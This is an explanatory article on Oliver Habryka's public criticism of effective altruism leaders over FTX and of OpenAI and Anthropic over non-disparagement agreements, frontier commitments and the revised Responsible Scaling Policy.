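# Oliver Habryka's public criticism of AI labs and effective altruism institutions

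## Who is Oliver Habryka, and what argument runs through the criticism?

Oliver Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that builds forums, venues and grantmaking tools for people who work on the dangers of advanced AI. He also publicly criticizes many institutions in that field. His targets include the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic; Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025; and the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. He posts most of his criticism on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI risk that Lightcone runs, and some on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site.

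Habryka has worked inside these institutions. In *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality*, Habryka (2019) mentions four years of work at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which organizes much of the movement, at LessWrong, and at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future. In a later funding application on Manifund, a site where projects raise money from donors, he writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, founded the LessWrong forum in 2009 and that it was close to dead by 2016. He says he rebuilt its software from scratch in 2017 and then recruited a team, which added the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 for technical research on keeping AI systems under human control. The team announced its new name, Lightcone Infrastructure, on October 1, 2021, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021).

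Lightcone now runs both forums and Lighthaven, a renovated hotel property in Berkeley where it hosts conferences and researchers. It helped build the process through which the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor group, distributed over $80 million in five years. The EA Forum runs on LessWrong's code. Lightcone also designed the websites for the forecast *AI 2027* and for AI Lab Watch, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*. So the people Habryka criticizes may well post on his forum, rent his rooms or help pay his staff. He therefore has information that outsiders lack, but both he and the people he criticizes have reasons to keep quiet.

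Some of the criticism grew out of work Lightcone chose to take on. Habryka says in the Manifund application that since early 2021 the organization has tried to take responsibility for the whole community's success, including jobs nobody else was doing. One of those jobs was investigating bad conduct. He and his colleague Ben Pace spent more than 200 hours on the collapse of Leverage Research, a research group with ties to the community. Habryka also held more than 15 interviews about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, which failed in November 2022. He has kept much of what he learned private because his sources asked for confidentiality.

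### The general argument

The argument, pieced together from several texts, runs roughly as follows. A group that gains money and standing attracts people who want those things, and existing members come under pressure to conform. Leaders start to guard the group's reputation, and bad news stops spreading. Newcomers and outsiders then judge the group by its standing and trust its institutions more than they should.

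The argument starts with a claim about incentives in Habryka's 2019 essay. He once believed that a community should simply give power to people with a good record of reasoning. He came to think that people mostly reach correct opinions where their social and financial rewards depend on being correct, so the same person can be excellent in one domain and badly wrong in another. Power brings strong incentives that rarely reward accuracy, so highly competent people in power often hold less accurate beliefs than competent people without it. On this view, better training in reasoning helps a community less than its members tend to assume, and designing checks on powerful people matters at least as much.

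Habryka defines integrity as "acting in accordance with your stated beliefs". He considers it more demanding than honesty, which only rules out direct falsehoods. A person with integrity must also tell others what actually seems true to them and act on it. Accountability is the external arrangement that makes people do what they said they would do. Its value depends on the audience. A very large audience will hold an organization only to the crudest values its members share, while a small, like-minded one will miss the organization's inconsistencies.

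Habryka's account of public relations follows from this. When an organization tries to answer to "the public", somebody misunderstands a statement, so the organization communicates less, which causes more misunderstanding and still less communication. Eventually a PR department filters everything, and it has little interest in whether observers form true beliefs. Habryka's remedy is for a small group of trusted people, such as auditors or a board, to examine the organization closely in a way that a wider audience can see. He labeled these ideas early-stage and offered no case studies. The essay is a plausible theory drawn from experience, but it does not measure how strongly power distorts judgment.

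In *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, Habryka (2023) suggests that idealistic groups end up doing reckless or immoral things mainly because their members want to fit in. He guesses that around 90 percent of people would adopt extreme beliefs or take part in seriously immoral acts if their social surroundings rewarded it.

The mechanism starts with an ordinary group that admires a demanding standard, such as helping as many people as possible. Members earn respect by showing devotion to it. If they feel insecure or compete for scarce resources, they show more devotion by making greater personal sacrifices. Those who find this excessive leave, a process Habryka calls evaporative cooling, and their departure raises the standard expected of everyone who stays. Nobody has to believe in the resulting standard, because members only have to do what they think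 others expect. Secrecy makes this worse because it keeps members from describing a decision to outsiders, who could tell them it sounds mad.

He thought EA and the rationality community (the people around LessWrong who try to reason more accurately) were especially vulnerable because they encourage ambition on a global scale, share few norms with older institutions, and attract people who have felt unwelcome elsewhere. He believed that money drew people to FTX, and that repeated purges of the less committed left the rest anxious to prove themselves.

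Habryka put at most a 50% probability on the whole hypothesis as the explanation for such cases, and that caution seems right. His best evidence is that Yudkowsky had described a similar dynamic in cults more than a decade earlier, before the community had scandals of its own to explain. The fit with FTX is weaker evidence, because Habryka formed his picture of life inside FTX after it collapsed. One reader suggested instead that the cause was people living and working together, as they did in each of the groups Habryka named. Someone replied that people do this in universities and religious communities too.

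Neither essay contains much about people who join a group for its money, or about leaders who suppress bad news. The evidence for those steps comes from the messages Habryka and Pace wrote when they closed an office.

### The closing of the Lightcone Offices

Lightcone ran the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley for people from the EA, rationality and AI risk communities, from August 2021 to March 24, 2023. Habryka and Pace (2023) estimate in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that 500 to 600 people used the space. Three organizations had their main office there, and rent alone was $70,000 a month. In the EA Forum thread *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, Lightcone put the total cost at around $3 million.

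Lightcone had planned to move its offices into the hotel that became Lighthaven, but Habryka decided to close them instead. He explained that the offices helped the surrounding community grow, so they were worth running only if that community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He no longer trusted that it was. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 had deepened his doubts, but they began earlier, and his explanation included a long list of worries from the month before.

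AI companies figure heavily in that list. Habryka wrote that people worried about AI risk had been responsible for a substantial share of progress toward the technology they feared, and that much safety research looked suspiciously like research to make AI more capable. In a January 2023 message, he added that the community's ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, an office that helped the community grow would also help the companies. Habryka wrote in the Manifund application that he knew of several people who took jobs advancing AI capabilities after a machine learning training course that Lightcone had co-founded. He gave no count, and nobody can say what those people would have done without it.

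The October list also contains his most direct evidence about reputation. He says several influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts and comments, or to threaten their authors with moderation. The topics were whether OpenAI took alignment seriously, the use of gene drives against malaria, and research on enhancing human intelligence. None of these people had first posted a counterargument. Habryka named neither them nor the posts, so readers have only his word, though as head of the forum he would be the one to receive such requests.

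Pace's reasons were partly practical, since running two sites split the team's attention and a permanent office left little room to experiment. Pace also had the impression that more newcomers than before wanted a well-paid job among pleasant people. One office user said it was often impossible to tell whether a newcomer was interested in the research or in learning how to get rewarded.

Pace's account of the guest list shows how misplaced trust could build up. Lightcone admitted people whose work it respected, but also people in good standing in the community, such as those with major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Over the previous year, Pace had relied mostly on the second criterion. An FTX grant therefore helped a person get into the offices, and being there presumably made them look more trustworthy to everyone else. In the thread *shutting down the lightcone offices*, a LessWrong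 reader asked why Lightcone had not been choosier. The answer from Lightcone's side was that the offices existed to serve the EA community and Lightcone could not decide alone who belonged to it.

Habryka also criticized himself. He worried that the offices had entrenched a social hierarchy, and he regretted giving in to pressure to exclude interesting but socially awkward people. He feared that making LessWrong look respectable had narrowed what people felt able to discuss there. He also suggested that he might be gloomy simply because his social world was becoming more professional and he missed the old one.

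Readers pushed back on several points, including Habryka's claim that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers mainly wanted to make the field look legitimate. One commenter, Thomas, put that share at 10 to 20 percent. Habryka replied that he would place nearly all of DeepMind's safety work in the category. Rohin Shah, who worked on that team, agreed that a good part of his own work fit and defended it as worth doing, but called the wider claim "pretty wild". The disagreement was partly about wording, because Habryka's phrase covered both persuading colleagues that a danger is real and improving the field's image, which are different activities.

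A philosopher who had been at Oxford in EA's early days made a more awkward objection. Pace had listed CEA and the public career of William MacAskill, a founder of EA, among the projects that lacked the right values, and had contrasted them with older AI risk and rationality groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher argued that if the community's great harm was to speed up AI, those older groups bore much of the blame, while CEA and MacAskill had helped to promote malaria charities and farm animal welfare. A reply in the thread said that Pace's complaint was about who benefited from Lightcone's work, which is true but does not resolve the inconsistency.

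The closure probably changed Lightcone more than the community. One commenter understood that the tenants had raised money for a new office within weeks, from the same pool of funders. Habryka later wrote in the Manifund application that two other Berkeley workspaces had copied the offices' format, though he presented this more as evidence of inventiveness than of impact. Asked how Lighthaven differed from the offices, Lightcone replied that it charges for most things, which makes relationships less "sycophantic", and that Lighthaven has 10 to 20 permanent residents, while the offices had more than 100 regulars.

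### The objection from cooperation

A community that keeps suspecting its own members may lose the ability to work together. In *robbensinger's shortform*, Bensinger passed on a complaint from an acquaintance named Duncan that the EA Forum had gone from a place to find allies to a "search for traitors". Duncan was describing the forum in general, not Habryka, but the worry applies to anyone who criticizes colleagues in public. People who expect an attack will share less, which also follows from Habryka's own theory. In 2019 he warned that punishing people for inconsistency makes them slow to change their minds. In 2023 he wrote that public conversation helps against conformity but can make it worse once it turns into persecution.

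Habryka answers that silence does more harm than speaking. Bensinger's thread also reproduces an exchange from December 2022, in which an anonymous person told Habryka that saying anything about FTX in public was extremely risky. Habryka replied that trust, including his own, was collapsing because no leader was speaking. He guessed, without showing a calculation, that talking might cost $1 billion to $2 billion, which he judged much less than the cost of silence. Even if he was right about the total, an organization that speaks may lose its donors while everybody shares the benefit of restored trust, so each organization still has reason to wait for another to go first.

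In the EA Forum thread about the offices, Habryka wrote that he had seen about a dozen cases in which MacAskill, formerly his boss at CEA, gave up some of the community's health or intellectual integrity for popularity. Someone who knew MacAskill replied that MacAskill found public life stressful and took it on out of duty. Another commenter, Ubuntu, called Habryka's tone "shockingly unprofessional and unconstructive". Habryka responded that intentions were beside the point and that the incentives against such criticism were already strong. Others held the same opinions, he said, but as far as he could tell only he had shared them with the wider community.

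Habryka later talked with MacAskill and withdrew some details, but he stood by most of the rest. He now saw the trouble at CEA more as others taking advantage of MacAskill, and he reported that both men thought MacAskill's staff had probably lied to them. His public comment had revealed a view that insiders had kept among themselves, and its mistakes came out only when he and MacAskill talked.

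## What does Habryka say EA leaders did wrong over FTX?

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. It had lent its customers' deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also founded, and Alameda had lost the money in cryptocurrency deals. *To what extent & how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime* (2024), a review on the EA Forum, quotes an estimate that customers lost $8 billion to $10 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. His ties to EA began when he was a student and MacAskill urged him to earn as much as he could and give it away. According to a profile by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Alameda's first 15 hires all came from EA. Bankman-Fried sat on the board of CEA's American arm until 2019. In 2022 his FTX Future Fund made grants to EA and AI safety projects, with MacAskill as an unpaid adviser. MacAskill and the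 fund's staff quit during the collapse, as Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*.

Habryka accuses EA's leaders of keeping warnings about Bankman-Fried to themselves, lending him their credibility anyway, and saying too little after FTX failed.

### The warnings

In a forum comment from the week of the bankruptcy, Habryka wrote that many people in EA leadership had told him not to trust Bankman-Fried. Almost everyone he talked to said he should assume that Bankman-Fried lied far more, and more strategically, than most people. None of them expected a large fraud. They also thought Bankman-Fried was vindictive, and they seemed afraid that he would find out who had talked. Anyone who gave Habryka details asked him to keep them confidential.

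The concerns dated from early 2018, when many of Alameda's staff left together. One of them, Tara Mac Aulay, had left CEA to co-found the firm. Her husband later wrote on the EA Forum that the group left at least partly over Bankman-Fried's business ethics. CEA heard about the dispute while Bankman-Fried was on its board. According to an account from CEA's side, someone there asked an investor whether Bankman-Fried should leave the board, and the investor saw no need.

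In March 2023 TIME reported that EA leaders had heard repeated warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried. Habryka, who had investigated the matter himself, judged the article basically correct, though he had not witnessed the conversations it described and suspected that some quotes exaggerated. He had learned similar details in early 2022 and noticed then that nobody seemed to be acting on them.

MacAskill's first public response, *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), does not address this charge. He wrote that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and felt rage at him and "self-hatred for falling for this deception", but he did not say whether anyone had warned him. Readers asked him whether he had known about the 2018 dispute when he agreed to advise the Future Fund.

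MacAskill's defenders in the thread pointed out that professional investors had also missed the fraud, although they stood to make or save billions by spotting it. That is a good answer to the claim that MacAskill should have detected the theft. But Habryka's complaint is about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty, which people close to Alameda's former staff were better placed to know about than investors were.

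### What Habryka knew, and the exchange with Yudkowsky

Habryka includes himself among those who failed. On November 16, 2022, he published a private conversation with Yudkowsky about what he had done before the collapse. He had sent some emails warning people about Bankman-Fried and written other messages that he never sent. He had also gathered his whole team, sworn them to secrecy, and told them about "pretty clearly illegal things" that Bankman-Fried was rumored to have done. The rumors were unconfirmed, but they convinced him that Lightcone should do as little business with Bankman-Fried as possible. He said he had failed to spread the word that FTX did not pass his due diligence.

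He gave his reasons in a later comment defending his colleague Ben Pace's decision to publish allegations against another organization, Nonlinear, without waiting for its reply. Habryka said he had let himself be intimidated over FTX and called his silence one of the worst mistakes of his career. He had also heard of people who meant to warn others but talked to Bankman-Fried first and came away disarmed, even though Bankman-Fried had not really answered their concerns. Habryka concluded that critics should not have to show their findings to the accused before publishing. This rule is reasonable for sources who fear retaliation, but it removes a chance to catch errors like the ones MacAskill pointed out to him about CEA.

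The conversation with Yudkowsky began as a reply to his post *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which absolved EA by arguing that the fault lay with FTX and that other people were overstating their own importance. Yudkowsky pointed out that Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, had praised the fantasy novelist Naomi Novik's books for their message about doing what is right even when it is hard, yet nobody would blame Novik for the missing deposits. He thought the same was true of the philosopher Peter Singer and the part of EA concerned with effective charities. He added that FTX had spent $210 million on naming rights for an e-sports team, more than all its donations to EA. People who know their own movement well but know little about the rest of FTX's business will tend to overrate their movement's role.

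Habryka agreed that most people in EA could have done little. But he and several leaders had information that Novik lacked, and they moved in the same circles as the people running FTX. He estimated that he shared about 30 percent of his friends with FTX's leadership, a figure he corrected from 75 percent when he published the private chat. He doubted that anyone in EA could have prevented the collapse, but he thought they could have kept so many projects from depending on FTX's money and kept people from holding Bankman-Fried up as a model of EA values.

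Yudkowsky replied that he had barely dealt with FTX himself. He had asked Bankman-Fried a couple of times for a long conversation but never got one. He was happy for Habryka to publish the exchange.

Other readers attacked the comparison more directly. One noted that Novik had never encouraged Ellison in person to get rich for the benefit of fantasy writers. Another, Milan Griffes, quoted the Sequoia profile, in which the FTX executive Nishad Singh said that Alameda "couldn't have taken off without EA". The profile is unreliable on details. It described a Japanese graduate student who had volunteered to help with Alameda's first trades, but the man himself commented in the thread that he was neither Japanese nor a graduate student, and that Alameda had paid him by the hour. Singh's remark carries more weight, because he was there. A third reader, David Mathers, sided with Griffes against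 Yudkowsky but warned against judging in hindsight, since there is nothing immoral about advising someone to start a business.

Yudkowsky was right about who took the money. His comparison of sums is less convincing, because what FTX spent when it was rich has little bearing on how Alameda found its first staff and lenders. Yudkowsky was mostly asking who caused the fraud, while Habryka was mostly asking why EA had tied itself so closely to a man many of its leaders distrusted.

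### The endorsements

Habryka holds MacAskill most responsible for those ties. He says MacAskill publicly endorsed Bankman-Fried several times despite many warnings, and he thought this alone should basically end MacAskill's role as a leader of EA. MacAskill had also put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk about investing in the purchase of Twitter. Habryka did not think the investment was a crazy idea, given how rich Bankman-Fried then appeared to be, but he called MacAskill's vouching for Bankman-Fried a straightforward mistake.

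Habryka's second example concerns 80,000 Hours, an EA career advice organization that MacAskill co-founded, which had interviewed Bankman-Fried and presented him as frugal. Habryka drafted a message asking the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, why he told this story when he knew that Bankman-Fried had a private jet and lived in one of the most expensive apartments in the Bahamas. He decided the message was too angry to send. After FTX collapsed, he wished he had sent it, because he thought it might have made Wiblin suspicious. But a conversation with Max Dalton persuaded him that EA's British members might have known much less about Bankman-Fried's life than people in the Bay Area did. He came to think it possible, though still unlikely, that Wiblin had believed the story.

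MacAskill came closest to answering this charge in his statement. He conceded that Bankman-Fried had enjoyed goodwill partly through his association with ideas MacAskill had spent his career promoting, and wrote that he was ashamed if this goodwill had "laundered fraud". He argued that EA had stressed honesty for years and that Bankman-Fried had ignored this.

Habryka thinks the conduct behind FTX was fairly normal for EA. In January 2023, in the messages collected in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he wrote that FTX was unusual in its scale but that its causes were not very unusual. The causes he meant were a loose attitude to honesty and a habit of pushing ahead with plans because the expected results seemed good. The next month, in *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka* (2023), he told Daniel Filan that the culture he had seen at CEA was a precursor of what happened at FTX.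 He said that some CEA staff had also answered to managers at Leverage Research and lied about it, and that people inside Leverage called them "spies". He also believed that CEA had announced its merger with Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge part of their income, during the week of a major conference so that people who might object would be too busy to respond.

Habryka later corrected some of this after talking with MacAskill. In the forum thread *Podcast with Oli Habryka on LessWrong Lightcone*, he reported that MacAskill had scheduled the merger announcement himself and was fairly sure that the timing was not tactical. Habryka also withdrew his claim that MacAskill had neglected his job as chief executive, since MacAskill had been working on the merger, fundraising and reorganizing the staff. His corrections did not include the Leverage story. Even if that story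 is accurate, secrecy about who employs whom is very different from taking customers' deposits, and Habryka offers the link between them as an impression.

Filan questioned whether FTX counted as an EA organization, since its main business was letting people trade cryptocurrency. Habryka pointed to its political advocacy and to the Future Fund, whose staff spent about half their time in FTX's Bahamas offices. He was confident that Bankman-Fried could have blocked or forced any of the fund's grants. He conceded that FTX and the fund were somewhat separate but considered them branches of one organization.

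In the interview, Habryka also finds it hard to propose a remedy. An acquaintance had suggested that EA publicly certify ten people as trustworthy, so that outsiders would know whose word to rely on. Habryka thought this would have made things worse. Anyone seeking money or influence would concentrate on winning over one of the ten, and a person with such an endorsement would be very hard to challenge. He was more interested in "scandal markets", where people bet on which prominent figures will turn out to be frauds. Someone set up several after the collapse and took them down when the people named complained.

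### The silence afterwards

Within about a week of the bankruptcy, Habryka pleaded with CEA and other EA organizations to discuss it openly. He feared they would work everything out in private and then present a tidy story as fact, and he thought this kind of image management had helped cause the disaster. Leaders said they had to consider the legal risk to the movement. Habryka replied that they mostly meant the risk to themselves and their employers. He began the comment by warning that he was probably putting things too strongly.

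He also estimated the legal risk. A forum post had warned that even a blameless witness can face large lawyers' bills. Habryka guessed that a leader who wrote publicly about FTX had less than a 10 percent chance of being drawn into substantial proceedings, and that these would take about $10,000 and 25 hours. At 10 percent, the expected loss is $1,000 and two and a half hours. He said he was no lawyer and might be totally wrong.

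The calculation covers only a witness, not organizations that had taken FTX's money and might have to repay it. One was Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA. Habryka noted in *Habryka's quick takes* that the charity's American arm later asked a court to approve a $22.5 million settlement with the FTX estate, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

MacAskill gave a different reason for his silence. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), he wrote that Mintz, the law firm investigating the matter for Effective Ventures, strongly opposed his speaking publicly because he might influence other witnesses. He recalled the firm saying, roughly, that one of his drafts was on the line where it would consider resigning. Effective Ventures generally followed Mintz's view but could not share its legal advice with him, so he struggled to judge the risk himself. In April 2024,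 he told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he had wanted to discuss FTX since the collapse and had spent much of the previous year writing and rewriting posts about it.

This is a serious answer to the third charge as it applies to MacAskill. Habryka's estimate covered the cost of lawsuits, not the risk of spoiling an investigation. But it doesn't answer the first two charges, which concern what leaders did before the collapse, and a law firm's investigation is not the open discussion Habryka had asked for. The April 2024 forum review found that a long reckoning with EA's part in the crime did not seem to have happened yet. The post "Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures" appeared on October 28, 2024, almost two years after the bankruptcy.

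### Lightcone's own FTX money

Lightcone had received grants from FTX too, which Habryka put at around $4 million in a forum exchange about the estate's lawsuit. Most of the money went on the Lightcone Offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. FTX had also covered a $1 million escrow deposit for Lightcone. Habryka said the deposit had never belonged to Lightcone and was still with the title company, which had been unable to reach anyone at FTX to return it.

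The estate's complaint lists payments from March 3 to October 3, 2022, and Habryka agreed that this was roughly right. He says he learned of the warnings in early 2022, so most of the payments probably arrived after he had reason to distrust Sam Bankman-Fried.

Habryka offered the estate a settlement, which he put at roughly $700,000 in one account and $900,000 in another. He said the offer was a large fraction of Lightcone's assets and more than Lightcone had left unspent or uncommitted when FTX failed. The estate rejected it without making a counteroffer and sued for the full $5 million, including the escrow deposit. Habryka said Lightcone would fight the claim.

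A commenter asked why Habryka, who had written so much about the harm from FTX, had not returned its money as Effective Ventures did. Habryka answered that the money was gone and that Lightcone was in the red until around the third quarter of 2023. He had asked his two biggest funders for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover existing debts. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had paid for the Effective Ventures settlement. If so, the difference between the two organizations was partly due to Open Philanthropy's decision. Another commenter sided with the creditors, arguing that charities at least got some good work out of the money, while FTX's customers got nothing.

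The lawsuit also put Habryka in a position much like that of the leaders he had criticized. He admitted leaving some of the estate's letters unanswered in 2023. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and nearly every one he interviewed told him to wait. He now thinks that advice was mistaken. He considers "my lawyer told me so" a bad excuse for immoral behavior in general, though he did not feel very guilty about his own decision.

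He was still more open than most people in his position. When a reader of *Lightcone Infrastructure is looking for funding* warned that talking about possible repayments might encourage a lawsuit, Lightcone replied that it had consulted its legal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality, and had deliberately chosen to discuss them. But when asked whether the Center had made the estate an offer of its own, Habryka said he could not answer without risking legal privilege, and that he hated the rule.

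## What does Habryka hold against OpenAI and Anthropic?

Habryka thinks the leading AI companies are taking an unacceptable risk with everyone's lives, and that people from his own community helped to start them. He also criticizes contracts that stop former employees from speaking against the companies, and he says Anthropic's staff won people's trust with promises that the company later dropped. Most of his detailed criticism concerns Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which presents itself as the more careful company.

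### OpenAI and the firing of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and its job was to make sure the company's technology benefited humanity. It had expected pressure from investors but misjudged how strongly the staff would object. Altman returned as chief executive within a week.

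Two of the four directors who fired Altman had ties to EA. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, had been an OpenAI director some years earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives discussed cutting the company's links to EA shortly before the firing, when Bankman-Fried's trial had just embarrassed the movement.

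Reporters later filled in much of what the board had left out. The New Yorker reported that Altman had approached directors one at a time about replacing Toner, who had co-written a paper that seemed to criticize OpenAI. Some directors thought he had misrepresented their views to one another. A person familiar with Altman's side conceded that he had been clumsy but denied that he had tried to manipulate the board. The Washington Post reported that senior employees had also complained to the directors about Altman. He returned to the board in March 2024 after a law firm's review, of which OpenAI released only a summary.

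The directors said almost nothing about this at the time. Some LessWrong readers could not understand why, since opinion seemed to move in the board's favor whenever a plausible explanation appeared. Habryka had made a similar argument about EA's leaders and FTX. The later reports make the firing look more justified than it did that week. A fuller statement might have won the directors some support, though many employees hoped to sell shares and may have sided with Altman anyway.

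### The secret non-disparagement agreements

According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI had also been asking departing employees since at least 2017 to promise never to criticize the company. If they refused, it threatened to take back equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars.

In mid-2024, after this became public, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign similar agreements that also barred them from mentioning the agreements. He said the company had offered at least one person a significant financial incentive to sign. He knew of nothing like OpenAI's threat to withhold equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad. He was relying on private information, and he would not say how many people had signed or whether his source had broken a contract by telling him.

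Several current and former employees replied that they were under no such agreement. The denials from current staff were weak evidence, because OpenAI had presented its agreements only when people left. One reader worried about encouraging informants to break promises of secrecy. Another partly defended such contracts, arguing that a company that fires someone for good reasons might fairly pay that person not to complain publicly. But a much narrower agreement would serve that purpose, and the person could be free to disclose it.

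Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish answered for the company in comments collected as *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied these agreements to vested equity, but had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default and in some contracts outside the United States. The company had since decided that the terms conflicted with its mission, and had been removing them since June 1. Anyone who had signed was now free to say so, and McCandlish regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" on this point.

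Habryka said the word "unclear" looked to him like a straightforward lie. He was very confident that Anthropic had asked at least one employee to sign terms that plainly forbade mentioning the terms themselves. McCandlish then wrote that the company was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement. Habryka replied that this did not answer his question and asked for clear confirmation on the record.

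Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed a concealed agreement when he left in mid-2022 after six months at the company. He received cash for signing, and nobody threatened to take away pay he had already earned, though he had no equity to lose. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. Anthropic released him from the agreement when he asked.

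Habryka was right that the agreements existed and that some were secret. Anthropic's statement that it never put vested equity at risk also stands, which is an important difference from OpenAI. By McCandlish's dates, Anthropic had started changing its contracts some weeks before this exchange but had not told the public. One reader complained that it should have done so when the OpenAI story broke, without waiting for Habryka to press the matter.

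### The promise not to push the frontier

Habryka also believed that Anthropic had promised not to push forward the frontier, meaning the most capable AI anyone has built. An AI company that stayed slightly behind its rivals could study dangerous systems without giving those rivals a reason to hurry. He came to think that Anthropic had broken this promise, and he raised this with many of its employees, who often disagreed.

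Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, later asked LessWrong readers in *evhub's Shortform* what the company should do differently. Habryka's first request was that Anthropic publicly clarify what it had committed to in its early years about not advancing the state of the art. He also wanted truly independent members on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing Anthropic's board, and an end to any rules that let shareholders take away the trust's power. Hubinger had warned that he would probably not answer suggestions, to avoid revealing anything private.

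Habryka admits that the evidence for the promise is mostly private and looks ambiguous to outsiders. Ruben Bloom, who has worked on the LessWrong team, gives a similar account. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Bloom says that in 2022 Anthropic employees cited a commitment not to push the frontier as a reason to worry less. His account is useful, but he is part of Habryka's circle.

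Drake Thomas is a better witness because he works at Anthropic and so has reason to defend it. He agreed that talk of not pushing the frontier had helped the company recruit people concerned about safety, and thought it had helped more than Anthropic's formal safety policy did. His account makes it hard to dismiss the promise as a rumor among critics, though it does not show that the company ever made a formal one. By April 2026, Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model and its coding tool to be clearly at the frontier.

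### The Responsible Scaling Policy

When Habryka complained about the frontier, Anthropic employees pointed him to a firmer commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy the company had published in September 2023. The policy set out the protections Anthropic's models would need as they became more capable, and committed the company to pause training or delay release if it could not meet the requirements for a given level. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that this policy bound the company in advance, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Some told him they were aiming to protect their models from state-backed hackers and would pause if they couldn't.

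The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that nobody had been able to draw the clear lines the old policy needed. In May 2025 Anthropic had adopted stronger protections against misuse of its models because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

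The next levels posed a bigger problem because people generally took them to require defenses against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defenses in time without a pause, possibly of several years, or similarly burdensome restrictions. He did not think Anthropic should bear that burden alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive measures.

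Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core aim of such policies, and that early proposals for them included escape clauses. The escape clause in the second version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act. But Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

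Habryka agreed with much of this. He called the old policy "obviously unworkable", given what Anthropic was trying to do, and said that dropping it was right. He still thought that people who break promises should be held accountable, since otherwise promises lose their value. He appreciated Karnofsky's post as a reckoning with commitments the company had implied, and hoped it would lead to less hostile conversations. He also said Karnofsky had always been clear and consistent with him about the policy, but described his own dealings with other Anthropic staff on the subject as "pretty universally terrible".

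His main public evidence is an older exchange with Hubinger. A critic had written that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to continue. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the commitment to pause, and complained of "exceedingly lazy takes". Habryka says such responses were routine. He also set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

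After the revision, Hubinger said in his defense that he had been answering the claim that the policy drew no clear lines, and had never said that Anthropic would not move them. Someone replied in the thread that a pause had turned out to depend on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, a condition not stated in the policy. Hubinger's reading of his own words is fair, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and a reader would reasonably have taken his answer as reassurance about that.

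Thomas thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example but that Habryka was right about the general pattern. He wrote that Anthropic's tone, much of the first version's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism. He disclosed that staff had been discussing something like the new policy since January 2025, more than a year before the public heard about it.

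This is stronger support for Habryka than the exchange with Hubinger, because it comes from inside the company and covers many conversations. It doesn't show whether the employees misled anyone knowingly. Habryka doubts that Anthropic deceived them, because they were senior and had helped write the policy. He says they gained social approval for working at Anthropic and are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Thomas gives a more ordinary explanation, that no version of the policy made very clear what a "commitment" was, and that staff went by what its authors had meant, something like precedent, and a sense of which decisions would reasonably reduce risk.

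Karnofsky was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who made important plans because of it. He could not recall encountering such promises himself. Habryka has described his conversations in general terms without naming the employees, so outsiders cannot compare the employees' accounts with his.

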